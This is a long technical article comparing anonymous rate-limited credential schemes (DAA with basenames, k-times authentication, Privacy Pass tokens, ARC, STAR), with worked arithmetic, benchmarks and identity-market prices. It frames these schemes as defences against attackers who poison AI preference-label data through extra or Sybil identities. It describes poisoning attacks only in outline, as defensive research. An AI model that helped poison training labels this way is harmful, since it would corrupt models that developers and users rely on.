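
DAA has been much more widely installed than used. Smyth and colleagues cite estimates that more than 500 million computers contained a version 1.2 TPM and that owners had switched on only 5% of these TPMs. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008) moved the scheme to elliptic curves, which made keys and signatures much shorter, and TPM 2.0 supports that approach. But TPMs no longer have to support DAA to get security certification, because Common Criteria (2025), an international certification scheme, has treated elliptic-curve DAA as an optional package since 2021.

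Intel built a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), into many of its processors. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, Intel shut down the service that checked EPID signatures on 2 April 2025. It had already dropped EPID from its newer server processors, mainly because data centres preferred a method that gave them more control and relied less on Intel. An internet standard for DAA is also in doubt, because the draft by Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026), *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, expired in September, six months after its last revision.

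Some versions of DAA can't enforce a quota. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022), a specification for login devices, leaves out the basename so that nobody can link a device's registrations with different websites. But without a basename, there is no repeated tag to reveal excess submissions.

The use of DAA closest to rating has lasted better. Brave, another browser company, collects searches and page visits from users who opt in to its Web Discovery Project, and uses them to improve its search engine. Brave's *Web Discovery Project Overview* calls the project "heavily inspired by" a Cliqz system, and *What is the Web Discovery Project?* still describes the data as unlinkable. In 2024 one of Brave's developers released a DAA library for the project, which *anonymous-credentials* (Andries, 2024) describes as covering only the signing side. *Scrappy* (2023), a research proposal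 for private rate limits, also draws on DAA, and stops a user from making more than one valid signature for a given period.

### Turning basenames into quotas

In the original scheme, a basename was usually either random or based on the name of the company checking the signature. Catarineu and colleagues realised that a collector could enforce a quota by restricting which basenames it accepts. If the only valid basenames are the numbers from 0 to N − 1, a user can sign N messages without repeating a tag. The (N + 1)th message must reuse a basename, so its tag will match an earlier one.

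That gives each user a fixed allowance for as long as the credential lasts. To renew the allowance, Catarineu and colleagues added the time, divided by the length of the period and rounded down. If the period is a day, labels sent at 9:00 and 23:00 get the same value, and one sent after midnight gets the next. They also added a digest, which is a piece of text calculated from the message, so that different kinds of message can have different limits. The full basename is:

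⟨digest of the message, ⌊time ÷ period⌋, nonce⟩

The nonce is the slot number, from 0 to N − 1. A collector can apply several rules at once by asking for one signature per rule, each with its own basename. The collector accepts the message only if every tag is new. Cliqz used two rules for search data, limiting each user to five queries a day and to sending any particular query once a day.

A collector of preference labels could use a similar pair of rules. These rules are a worked example in Cliqz's notation, and nobody has tested them on raters.

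| Rule | Digest | Period | N | Basename for a label on comparison 8841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 labels a day | "label-day" | 1,440 minutes | 20 | ⟨label-day, 2026-12-05, 13⟩ |
| One label per comparison | "label-pair" and the comparison's number | 2⁵⁰ minutes | 1 | ⟨label-pair 8841, 0, 0⟩ |

The second period is about two billion years, so its time value is always 0 and the allowance never renews. The digests start with different words so that a basename under one rule can't accidentally match a basename under the other.

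### The first, twentieth and twenty-first labels

When the rater submits her first label of the day, her software needs an unused slot. It picks slots in a random order, because using them in order would reveal to the collector how many labels she had already sent. The software keeps one random key and a count of the labels sent, so it doesn't have to store a list of used slots. It encrypts the count under that key with format-preserving encryption, which turns each number from 0 to 19 into a different number in the same range. A count of 0 might become slot 13, and a count of 1 slot 4.

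Her software adds one to the count, signs the label once for each rule, and sends the label, basenames and signatures over an anonymous connection. If it has recently sent something else, it first waits for a random time, which makes it harder to link the two messages by when they arrived. The collector then goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the message has the right form, with a real comparison number and a choice of one of the two answers.
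2. It checks both basenames against the label and the current time, and checks that the slot numbers are within range.
3. It verifies both signatures.
4. It extracts both tags and looks for them among the tags it has already stored.
5. If neither is there, it stores both and accepts the label.

The collector drops the label if any step fails, and stores neither tag.

By the twentieth label, her count is 19 and only one slot is left, say slot 6. She hasn't seen this comparison before, so both tags are new and the collector accepts the label. It now holds 40 tags from her, mixed in with everyone else's.

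Her software won't sign a twenty-first label because the count has reached 20. If she changes the software to get round this, the collector will still reject the label. If she invents a slot 20 or uses tomorrow's date, the label fails the second step. A made-up tag fails the third step because she can't produce a proof for it. If she uses slot 6 again, the basename and signature are valid, but the tag matches the one from her twentieth label, so the collector drops the new label at the fourth step. She can get another label accepted that day only by using somebody else's credential.

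The second rule applies even when she has unused slots. If her third label of the day is on a comparison she has already judged, the "label-day" tag is new but the "label-pair" tag repeats, so the collector drops the label.

The software uses up a slot before it knows whether the message arrived, so if the connection fails, the rater loses one of her 20 labels and, under the second rule, her only chance to judge that comparison. Resending exactly the same message would fix this if the first copy was lost, but if the first copy arrived, the collector would count the second as a repeat.

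### What a content rule can catch

A rule that depends on content works only if people can't get a new basename by making small changes to the same content. In an example from Catarineu and colleagues, someone searches for "hotels in paris", "hotel on paris" and "Hotel IN PARIS" to get three basenames for one query. Cliqz therefore had to convert all three to the same text before computing the digest. Preference labels have a similar problem if the digest comes from the text of the two answers, because swapping the answers would create a second basename. Using a comparison number assigned by the collector avoids this.

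The one-label rule is useful when the collector chooses the comparisons and shows each one to many raters, because it stops an attacker from using a whole day's quota on a single comparison. It does nothing against the attacker that Hillel and colleagues studied, who writes new prompts and votes on the answers, because every comparison that attacker judges is new.

A rule based on subject might do better. The digest could contain the name of any company mentioned in the prompt, with a limit of two labels a day for each company. This would slow down a narrow attack, in which someone with a single credential patiently promotes one false claim. But the rater's software and the collector must compute the same digest independently, so they need a fixed procedure, such as a list of names. An attacker could read the list and describe the company without naming it.

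### Changing the keys

Cliqz replaced the issuer's keys every three days, and each user had to join again to get a new credential. This makes many false identities harder to maintain, and because joining isn't anonymous, the issuer can look for suspicious patterns among the people who join. Replacing the keys also lets the collector delete its stored tags, because a new credential produces different tags even for the same basename.

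For the same reason, no limit can last longer than the keys. With three-day keys, a rater could judge the same comparison again on the fourth day, even under a rule meant to last two billion years, so the collector would have to withdraw each comparison before the keys changed. The keys should also change at midnight, because a rater who got a new credential at noon could send 20 labels that morning and 20 more that afternoon.

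This constraint is serious if the number of bad labels matters more than their share, because a daily limit then only delays an attacker. A third rule could limit each credential to 100 labels a month, but only if the keys also lasted a month. Attackers with many identities would then need to enrol only once a month instead of every three days, and a stolen credential would stay useful for longer.

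Short-lived keys also help protect a rater's anonymity if her computer is seized. There are only 20 possible "label-day" basenames a day, so anyone who obtained her secret key could calculate all her tags and find her labels in the collector's records. If her software deletes old keys when it replaces them, someone who seizes her computer can identify only her labels from the last few days.

### Speed

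The table shows what Catarineu and colleagues measured in 2018, when the system already served a few million people. The delivery times are 95th percentiles, meaning 95% of messages arrived at least that fast.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Join, in the user's browser | 20 ms, once every three days |
| Sign a message, in the browser | 5 ms |
| Sign a message, as an ordinary program | 0.4 ms |
| Verify a message, on the server | 6.8 ms |
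| Deliver a message without Tor | 0.229 seconds |
| Deliver a message over Tor to an ordinary server | 3.25 seconds |
| Deliver a message over Tor to a server inside the Tor network | 2.57 seconds |

One processor core can verify about 150 messages a second at 6.8 milliseconds each. Cliqz's users sent an average of three or four messages a minute, so a core could serve roughly 2,500 active users. Raters would send far fewer messages. If a million people each submitted 20 labels a day with two signatures per label, and each signature took 6.8 milliseconds to verify, verification would occupy just over three cores. The computation that the cryptography requires is therefore not a good reason to reject an anonymous quota.

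The delay over Tor hardly matters either, because a training run doesn't need a label within three seconds. Getting Tor to work inside a browser was harder, because Catarineu and colleagues had to convert the Tor software and send its traffic through a bridge, a server that passes messages into the network. If the collector also ran the bridge, it could match messages going in with messages coming out and identify their senders. They also tested a bridge run by a third party, but called the whole arrangement experimental and said it needed an independent review.

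### False messages within the limit

If the rater in the example had chosen the worse answer all 20 times, the collector would have accepted all 20 labels. Catarineu and colleagues claim protection only against attackers with one credential or very few. The quota also depends on the issuer, because someone who received a new credential for every label could submit any number of labels.

Someone who exceeds the quota loses the extra labels but faces no other penalty. The collector can't ban the credential because it doesn't know which one was used, though other schemes can identify a user who goes over the limit. EPID, unlike the Cliqz system, lets a verifier put an unwanted signature on a public list, and everyone who signs afterwards has to prove that they didn't make that signature. A collector could use such a list to shut out the sender of an obviously poisoned label without identifying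 them. But the proof gets longer with every signature on the list, and the collector could just as easily shut out raters whose opinions it disliked.

Catarineu and colleagues measured how fast their system ran, and their results show that a company can run an anonymous quota for millions of people. They did not measure how much false data the system kept out.

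## Credentials that work at most k times

In 2004, the year DAA appeared, Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako of the Japanese company NEC proposed a stronger deterrent than rejecting the extra submission. Their paper, *k-Times Anonymous Authentication*, describes a credential that keeps its owner anonymous for k uses but reveals her name if she tries one more. They had in mind trial viewing of films, voting and electronic coupons. They also objected that DAA had no provision for more than one use, a gap that Catarineu and colleagues later closed with numbered basenames.

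### How a second use reveals a name

The issuer publishes a number b. When a rater enrols, she and the issuer choose her secret key x together, without revealing it to the issuer. Her software calculates bˣ, her public identifier, and enters it beside her name on a public list. The issuer signs her key only after that. If the issuer signed first, the rater could quit the enrolment and keep a working credential with no entry on the list, and nobody could trace it.

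Each collector announces its name and its limit k. Hashing these with each slot number from 1 to k gives k tag bases, each a pair of numbers (t, u). Because every collector has its own tag bases, one credential works with many collectors, and each can set a different limit.

To send a label, the rater's software picks an unused slot, receives a random number r from the collector, and calculates a tag in two parts:

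first part = tˣ

second part = (bʳ × u)ˣ

The first part serves the same purpose as a DAA tag. The second part equals (bˣ)ʳ × uˣ, which is the rater's identifier raised to the power r and multiplied by a mask, uˣ, that only she can calculate.

For example, suppose we work with remainders after division by 23, b is 4, the slot's tag base is (2, 3), and the rater's key is 7. Her identifier is 4⁷, which leaves 8. The first part of her tag is 2⁷, which leaves 13, and the mask is 3⁷, which leaves 2. If the collector sends the random number 5, the second part is 8⁵ × 2, which leaves 9. If she then changes her software to reuse the slot and the collector sends 2, the second part is 8² × 2, which leaves 13.

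| Use of the slot | Collector's random number | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Second | 2 | 13 | 13 |

The collector sees 13 twice in the first column of tags and divides one second part by the other. The mask is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the identifier raised to the difference between the two random numbers, and taking the matching root gives the identifier itself:

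bˣ = (second part ÷ second part′)^(1/(r − r′))

Here 9 ÷ 13 is 6, because 6 × 13 = 78, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The difference between 5 and 2 is 3, so the collector needs the cube root of 6. Powers repeat every 11 steps in this example, and 3 × 4 = 12 counts as 1, so raising a number to the fourth power undoes cubing it. The cube root is 8, because 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves a remainder of 8. The collector looks up 8 on the list and finds the rater's name. Anyone with the collector's records can do this calculation without the issuer's help.

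A single tag doesn't reveal who the rater is, because the collector knows neither which identifier it contains nor the mask. At realistic sizes, this privacy depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, as DAA's does.

### Proving that a tag is genuine

A cheating rater could defeat the tracing equation by sending a random number as the second part. Each label therefore comes with a zero-knowledge proof that both parts use the same x, that the issuer has signed that x, and that the tag base is one of the collector's k, without revealing which one. A collector that knew a label was somebody's third could rule out everyone who had sent a different number of labels, so Teranishi and colleagues hide the slot, which the Cliqz version of DAA leaves visible.

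The rater's software can hide which slot it is using because proofs of this kind are easy to fake when the challenge is known in advance. With a quota of 20, the software fakes proofs for the 19 slots it isn't using and makes a real proof for the one it is. The 20 challenges have to add up to a hash of the whole message, so the software can choose only 19 of them freely. At least one proof must therefore be real, and the collector can't tell which.

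The same proofs protect honest raters from false accusations. Every entry in the collector's log needs a proof that only someone who knows x can make, so the issuer and collectors can't invent a second use and blame an honest rater for it, even if they all work together. If tracing produces an identifier that isn't on the list, the issuer must have removed it. A collector can still delete log entries to protect a friend.

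The public list is itself a privacy problem because it shows who has signed up to rate. Teranishi and colleagues offer a variant in which the list holds a hash of each identifier, along with the member's name encrypted under that identifier. Only the issuer and the member know whose entry it is, until a second use exposes the identifier, which can then be used to decrypt the name.

This proof grows with the quota, because a limit of 1,000 needs 1,000 alternatives. Teranishi and Sako's *k-times Anonymous Authentication with a Constant Proving Cost* offered two remedies in 2006. In one, the rater's software hides the slot number as a string of binary digits and proves that the number lies between 1 and k. That takes five digits for a quota of 20 and ten for 1,000. In the other, the collector publishes its signatures on the numbers from 1 to k, and the software proves that it holds one of them,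 which takes the same amount of work for any quota.

The version with published signatures has a loophole, because the collector can secretly give somebody a signature on k + 1. A developer gathering labels for its own model has little reason to do that, but the operator of a public leaderboard might have one. The version with binary digits is therefore better for anyone who wants to audit such a site, because it lets outsiders check that the limit held.

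### Quotas that refresh

In the NEC schemes, the k uses have to last for the life of the credential. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents a scheme that renews the allowance every period. The paper's main example is close to the problem of poisoned feedback. Sensors in cars report dangerous roads anonymously, and an attacker captures a sensor with valid keys and uses it to send false reports. The system limits how many reports one sensor can send every quarter of an hour.

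The rater's credential contains a secret seed for a function f, whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed. For slot i in period t, her software sends two values:

serial number = f(0, t, i)

second part = identifier × f(1, t, i)ᴿ

R is a random number from the collector. Tracing works much as before, except that the mask is raised to a power instead of the identifier. Two uses of one slot give two equations with the same mask, and the collector can solve them for the identifier. Since the period is an input to f, the rater gets new serial numbers every day from the same credential, without going back to the issuer.

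Camenisch and colleagues counted the multi-base exponentiations their scheme requires, each of which raises a few large numbers to powers and multiplies the results. The user performs 35 for each submission and the verifier performs 20. If the limit is one submission per period, the user performs only 13. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen allowed only one submission per period and required 57 exponentiations plus 68 for every bit of protection against cheating, or 1,417 at a modest 20 bits.

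The rater and the collector also have to agree on the time. A rater who could choose the period freely would get extra quotas. A collector that gave one rater a slightly different period from everyone else could recognise her labels by it. Worst of all, if her software accepted the same period twice, she would unknowingly reuse her serial numbers, and the collector could calculate her identity. Camenisch and colleagues recommend that the software check that the clock hasn't gone backwards since the last submission.

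### Forgiving accidents

Repeats can also come from honest devices. A sensor may restart and forget that it has already sent today's reading, or a rater may restore her laptop from a backup that contains an old count. Camenisch and colleagues therefore designed an extension that tolerates up to m repeats over a longer interval, such as a year. If a rater has no repeats, all her submissions stay unlinkable. If she has between one and m, the collector can link the repeated submissions to each other under a pseudonym that lasts for that interval, but does not learn her name. If she exceeds m repeats, the collector learns her identifier.

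The extension works like a set of simultaneous equations. Suppose the collector tolerates two repeats a year. Each tag mixes the rater's identifier with two masks that stay the same all year and a third that belongs to the slot. If she repeats two different slots, the four tags from those slots contain five unknowns: her identifier, the two yearly masks and the two slot masks. The collector can't solve for any of them. A repeat on a third slot brings the total to six tags and six unknowns, so the collector can work out who she is. Each extra repeat allowed makes every submission larger and slower to check.

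### Drop the label, link it or name the rater?

A collector can drop an extra label, link it to other repeats, or find out who sent it. Dropping it is the best option when the raters are volunteers.

Revealing who cheated is most useful when nobody can check for repeats immediately. If someone spends the same electronic coin in two shops that compare records in the evening, the goods are gone before the shops notice, and fear of exposure is the only deterrent. A collector of preference labels can check every tag before accepting the label, or even as late as the night before training. Because the extra label never reaches the model, learning who sent it adds little protection.

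The penalty would also tend to fall on the wrong people. Exposure does very little harm to an attacker who enrolled under a false name or bought somebody else's credential, and an attacker who keeps to 20 labels a day never triggers it. It mostly threatens volunteers who enrolled under their real names and have unreliable laptops. If a thief copies a rater's credential, the thief's labels will sooner or later use the same slots as hers, and the collector will learn her name, not the thief's. That could seriously harm a rater who judges answers about her own government and relied on the system to keep her anonymous.

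Identifying raters who exceed their quota is easier to justify in paid work. A rater who can earn money from extra labels has a reason to cheat, and several companies might accept the same credential without immediately comparing tags. Camenisch and colleagues also describe an option that lets a collector calculate all of a cheat's past and future serial numbers, so it could remove every label from that credential. This would be useful for cleaning a dataset, but only if the attacker is careless enough to exceed the quota. For a collector that mainly wants to find faulty software, linking repeats under a pseudonym is a reasonable compromise.

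### One-use tokens

A simpler way to enforce a quota is to hand out a fixed number of tokens, as can be done with Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous tokens. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a post by the web security company Cloudflare, explains how the standard can limit each user's requests. The rater logs in, and the issuer gives her, say, 20 tokens for the day. She spends one with each label, and the collector rejects any token it has seen before.

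The issuer signs the tokens blind so that it cannot recognise them later. The rater's software picks a random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer. The issuer signs that version, and the software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.

With tiny RSA numbers, the public rule could be that a signature is valid if its cube, divided by 33, leaves the signed number as the remainder. Suppose the rater's number is 5. Her software picks a random number, 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer uses its private key to find 28, whose cube leaves a remainder of 7. Her software divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5. Her token is the pair (5, 14), but the issuer has seen only 7 and 28.

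Cloudflare lists three drawbacks. Each token takes about half a kilobyte of data, so 1,000 requests take about 500 kilobytes. A token isn't safe to use at more than one website, because the sites could compare records. Nobody can cancel tokens once a user has them, so an attacker can keep using them after a site notices the attack.

These drawbacks matter less for labels than for web traffic. A rater's twenty daily tokens take up about 10 kilobytes, a single collector doesn't need tokens that work elsewhere, and a rater who turns hostile has at most one day's supply left. Signing a token takes the issuer 2.69 milliseconds in Cloudflare's test, and checking it takes 0.037 milliseconds. For a million raters with 20 labels each, signing and checking would take about 15 hours a day on one processor core.

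Timing is a more serious problem. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, point out that users have to return for new tokens, perhaps identifying themselves each time. If a rater fetches tokens at 9:02 and an anonymous label arrives at 9:03, a company that both issues tokens and collects labels can guess that the label is hers. The rater's software could avoid this by fetching the next day's tokens every night at a random time, whether or not she plans to rate anything.

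Tokens also can't enforce a rule such as one label per comparison, because the number inside a token is random and unrelated to what the rater is judging. Enforcing such a rule requires a credential whose tags depend on the comparison, as in DAA with basenames.

### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the design in the draft specification by Yun and Wood, avoid the repeated trips to the issuer. The rater enrols once and her software then produces the one-use tags itself. The tag formula in the draft is:

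tag = (m₁ + nonce)⁻¹ × T

Here m₁ is a secret in the rater's credential, and the nonce is the slot number, which starts at 0. T is a hash of the "presentation context", a piece of text that both sides know. For a daily quota, the context could be "labels, 5 December 2026". The next day's context gives a new T, so the quota resets. A second context could contain the number of a comparison, with a limit of one use.

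In the notation of the earlier examples, ARC's tag is T raised to the exponent 1/(m₁ + nonce), the same kind of function Camenisch and colleagues used in 2006. If T is 2 and m₁ is 7, the exponents for slots 0, 1 and 2 are 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9. Because the powers of T repeat every 11 steps, these exponents are equivalent to 8, 7 and 5, and the tags are 3, 13 and 9. ARC keeps the same base for every slot and changes the exponent, while DAA changes the base and keeps the same exponent.

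The rater's software hides the slot number from the collector by sending a Pedersen commitment. This is G raised to the slot number, multiplied by H raised to a random number, where G and H are fixed public values. Every slot number fits the commitment with some choice of random number, so the commitment reveals nothing about the number. The software can't later switch to a different slot number, because that would require knowing how G and H are related, and nobody does. A proof based on binary digits then shows that the hidden number is below the limit and is the one in the tag.

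As in DAA, a rater who reuses a slot number loses a label but stays anonymous. Her software can also send many labels at once. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a related design, don't allow this because the server has to return an updated balance after each use.

Hiding the slot number makes each message larger, but not by enough to matter to a rater. An earlier version without this proof needed 288 bytes per use in Cloudflare's tests. Akama and colleagues report 1,248 bytes for the newer version with a limit of 100, and the formula in the draft gives about 1,000 bytes for a limit of 20.

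Only someone with the issuer's private key can check an ARC tag. That is convenient if one company both issues credentials and collects labels. But if a data company enrols the raters and an AI developer collects their labels, the developer would need that key, which would also let it create credentials. An outside auditor would also need the key to check the quota.

Another reason to doubt ARC's future is that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has stopped working on it. The history of IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) records that the working group stopped on 22 July 2026 because it had failed to find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable even against quantum computers, and it wanted to concentrate on alternatives that could. The draft by Yun and Wood expired in September, along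 with the group's other ARC document. A collector could still build on ARC with existing open-source code, but it would have to maintain the system itself and shouldn't expect browsers to support it.

### Trusting the server's hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow because the rater's software has to prove something to the collector about a secret the collector can't see. In STAR, a system published in October 2026, Akama and colleagues instead put the check inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into.

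At registration, the service checks the user's identity. The sealed program then creates a secret user number and sends it to the user in encrypted form, along with a code that proves it is genuine. For each request, the user's software encrypts the time period, a counter and the secret number so that only the sealed program can read them. The program checks that the code is valid, the period is current and the counter is below the limit. It then calculates a tag:

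tag = Hash(period, counter, user number)

The service receives only the tag and looks for it in a list, as in the other schemes. An ordinary hash is enough here because the program reads the secret directly and needs no proof about it.

Storing a count for each user inside the sealed area would have been simpler, but the service might have identified users by watching which part of the memory the program read. Akama and colleagues designed the program so that its steps and memory use don't depend on any secret, and checked this with an automated tool. Before sending anything, the user's software can request evidence that the processor is running the published program.

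STAR is much faster than the alternatives they tested on the same cloud server.

| System | Requests per second, per core | Data per request |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | about 13,900 | 192 bytes |
| ARC, limit of 100 | 493 | 1,248 bytes |
| Scrappy, which builds on DAA | 185 | 261 bytes |

That speed is valuable to a website under attack from a flood of connections, which is the problem Akama and colleagues built STAR to handle. A company collecting labels would gain very little from it. If a million raters each sent 20 labels a day, they would keep one processor core busy for about 24 minutes a day with STAR and a little over 11 hours with ARC, so STAR would save less than half a core.

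In exchange, raters would have to trust a machine owned by the party they are hiding from. Akama and colleagues do not consider attacks on the hardware or leaks through timing or the processor's cache, and they ran their memory check outside the sealed environment, where the tool was available. Unlike ARC and DAA, their scheme also has a private key that would let a collector who extracted it from the sealed program link each rater's entire history. If the collector had kept the encrypted messages, it could use the key to decrypt them all and read the user numbers.

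### Quantum computers

A quantum computer powerful enough to break elliptic curves would let an attacker forge credentials for DAA, ARC and similar schemes. Collectors could switch systems once such a machine was close. Linking is harder to deal with because it works on old records.

In the small ARC example, the tags 3, 13 and 9 look unrelated, but a quantum computer could work out which power of 2 gave each of them. The powers are 8, 7 and 5, and their reciprocals are 7, 8 and 9. Because the reciprocals are consecutive, all three tags came from one credential. A collector that stored a year's tags could group them by rater in this way. It should therefore delete tags as soon as the period ends, though raters would have to trust that it had.

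Blind RSA tokens don't have this weakness, although a quantum computer could forge them. In the earlier example, the 7 that the issuer signed could have been any of the possible numbers, each with a different random disguise, so even a faster computer couldn't work out the original number from the issuer's records. STAR's tags are also hard to attack because they come from a hash, but its encryption uses an elliptic curve. The developers could replace that encryption with a quantum-resistant method that is already standard.

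Credentials are much harder to replace. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) reports that a system built from general-purpose parts took 660 milliseconds to produce a proof of 112 kilobytes. A dedicated design based on lattice problems, which quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently, needed about 500 milliseconds and just under 80 kilobytes, but had no built-in limit on the number of uses. A newer technique may need 7.5 kilobytes and less than 50 milliseconds, but so far only for blind signatures, not for a full credential.

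Cloudflare considers these proofs too slow or too large for web traffic, where a page may have to load in a fraction of a second. But a rater who has just spent two minutes comparing two answers won't notice another half-second, and 20 proofs of 80 kilobytes each come to 1.6 megabytes a day, less than many web pages. A million raters would send 1.6 terabytes a day, a real but manageable expense, and the collector could delete each proof after checking it. The obstacles that ended the work on ARC may therefore matter less for collecting labels.

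Song, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication*, describe the first lattice version of k-times authentication that lets each collector add or remove members, even those who haven't reached the limit. Their tracing equation uses subtraction where the 2004 one uses division. The second part of the tag is the rater's identifier multiplied by the collector's random number, plus a mask. If the mask is 4, the identifier is 8 and the random numbers are 5 and 2, the two results are 44 and 20. The results differ by 24 and the random numbers by 3, and dividing 24 by 3 gives back the identifier, 8. The real scheme does this with long lists of numbers. Song and colleagues say that it sends less data than the earlier lattice scheme, whose designers didn't present a concrete version.

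### Choosing a scheme

For a volunteer project with one collector and one daily limit, blind RSA tokens are the sensible starting point. They follow an existing standard, cost little to run, and keep old labels unlinkable even if quantum computers arrive. An honest rater who exceeds the quota loses at most one label. The main precaution is for raters to fetch tokens on a schedule unrelated to when they rate.

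To also limit labels per comparison or per subject, a collector needs a credential that can compute tags from a context. DAA with basenames has run at that scale and works with a public key. ARC hides the slot number and lets a rater keep one credential for much longer, but it is a riskier choice because it lost its standard. The schemes that identify raters who cheat suit paid raters better than volunteers.

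The times below come from different machines and years, so only large differences between them mean anything.

| Scheme | Who can verify | Parallel use | Cost per label | What raters must trust | If someone exceeds the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAA with basenames | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes | 6.8 ms to verify each signature | The cryptography, and a crowd large enough to hide visible slot numbers | Collector drops the label |
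| k-times authentication, 2004 | Anyone with the public key | Security proof covers one use at a time | Grows with k | The cryptography, and their own software never to repeat a slot | Anyone with the log can name the rater |
| Periodic version, 2006 | Anyone with the public key | Security proof covers one use at a time | 35 exponentiations for the rater, 20 for the collector | The cryptography, their own software and an honest clock | Collector can name the rater, at once or after m repeats |
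| Privacy Pass with blind RSA | Anyone with the public key | Yes, one token each | 2.7 ms to issue, 0.04 ms to verify | That nobody matches the time of issue with the time of use | Issuer gives no more tokens; collector rejects reused ones |
| ARC | Only holders of the issuer's private key | Yes | 2 ms to verify, about 1 kB | The cryptography, until quantum computers can break it | Collector drops the label and can link it to one other |
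| STAR | Only the sealed program on the server | Yes | 0.07 ms to verify, 192 bytes | The processor's maker, and the collector not to break into its own hardware | Collector drops the request |

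## Giving each person only one credential

None of these schemes can detect whether ten credentials belong to ten raters or to one. Limiting each person to one credential depends on how the issuer checks people when they enrol.

Designers of anonymous collection systems have often set that problem aside. Catarineu and colleagues assume that Sybil attacks take more resources than they are worth, while conceding that attackers will probably always be able to create several identities. Davidson, Snyder and colleagues (2021) also put Sybil attacks out of scope in *STAR*, an older system from Brave's researchers that is unrelated to the sealed-processor design of the same name. STAR reveals a measurement from people's browsers only after enough users have sent the same one, so the concern there is that a dishonest server could add fake users to reach that number and expose the real ones. In a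 label collection, attackers would more likely add fake users to poison the model.

### The cost of extra identities

Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues (2020), in *TrollThrottle*, accept that some people will get extra identities and try to make them expensive. They designed their system for news sites troubled by astroturfing, in which a company or government pays for comments that look like independent opinion. Like the Cliqz system, it uses DAA with numbered basenames. Each person can post a fixed number of comments a day across all the participating sites, under any nicknames they like. Anyone who wants to post more has to hire people, bribe them or steal their identities. To send n messages in one period under a quota of k, an attacker needs:

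identities = ⌈n ÷ k⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, so 41 labels under a quota of 20 need three credentials. An attacker who can spread the work over d periods needs only ⌈n ÷ (k × d)⌉ credentials, because each one gets a new quota every period. If each credential can send 20 labels a day, sending 2,000 labels takes 100 credentials in one day, or 10 over ten days. At 30 cents per credential, the one-day attack costs $30 and the ten-day attack costs $3. At $50 per credential, they cost $5,000 and $500.

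Esiyok and colleagues applied the rule to the last week before the 2016 US election, when bots posted about 3.4 million election-related tweets. With a limit of 20 messages a day, the operators would have needed 24,178 identities. These would have cost $634,501 at about $26 each, the price people in a laboratory study wanted for their Facebook accounts. Poisoning a model can take far fewer messages. At the same price and daily limit, 2,000 labels would cost $2,600 in one day or $260 over ten.

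This estimate is the paper's only evidence that the limit would deter anyone. The tests measured computing costs, which came to $3.60 for all of Reddit's comments for a day.

### What identities sell for

Researchers have since measured some of these prices. Many online services check new users by texting a code to their phone, and sellers with racks of SIM cards receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the fees daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The averages in the table come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and cover the year to July 2025.

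Prices for stronger checks come from AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering firm that examined 25 dark web markets and forums. According to Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security*, a full identity pack contains a scan of an identity document, a matching selfie and personal details.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | 100, to send 2,000 labels in one day | 10, to send them over ten days |
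|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, UK | $0.10 | $10 | $1 |
| Phone verification, US | $0.26 | $26 | $2.60 |
| Phone verification, Australia | $3.24 | $324 | $32.40 |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | $493 | $49.30 |
| Identity pack, UK | $30–35 | $3,000–3,500 | $300–350 |
| Identity pack, US | $45–100 | $4,500–10,000 | $450–1,000 |
| Cryptocurrency account, already verified | $200–400 | $20,000–40,000 | $2,000–4,000 |

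These are prices for access to other services, so they only roughly indicate what a rater's credential would cost. Purchases can also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big seller and over 90% with another. If the less reliable seller charged for failures, each success would cost about $1.24, and 100 credentials would cost $124. Identity packs probably fail often too, because AMLTRIX attributes the much higher price of verified accounts to the difficulty of passing live video checks, which criminals pay someone else to do.

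Even so, a phone check alone is weak protection. At the US price, the 50 credentials needed to cast a thousand leaderboard votes in a day would cost an attacker $13. Document checks raise the cost of a quick attack to thousands of dollars, but an attacker who can wait ten days pays only hundreds.

### Six ways to check a rater

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a rate limit has to rest on something scarce that an attacker can't cheaply copy, and it counts phone numbers as scarce. That may be true for a website facing millions of automated requests, but it's much less true for a collector that a hundred false raters could harm.

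A phone check takes an honest rater a minute and reveals a number that may identify her. Its strength depends on the country. Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to ban SIM farms, and by September a Russian law had led sellers to withdraw Russian numbers.

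If a collector accepts only paying subscribers, an attacker who wants 100 accounts at $20 a month must spend $2,000 a month, though stolen accounts may be cheaper. Honest subscribers pay nothing extra, but the collector loses everyone who uses the free version. Esiyok and colleagues suggest that newspapers start with their subscriber lists, since paying a bill gives some assurance that a customer is real. AI developers with paying customers could do the same now.

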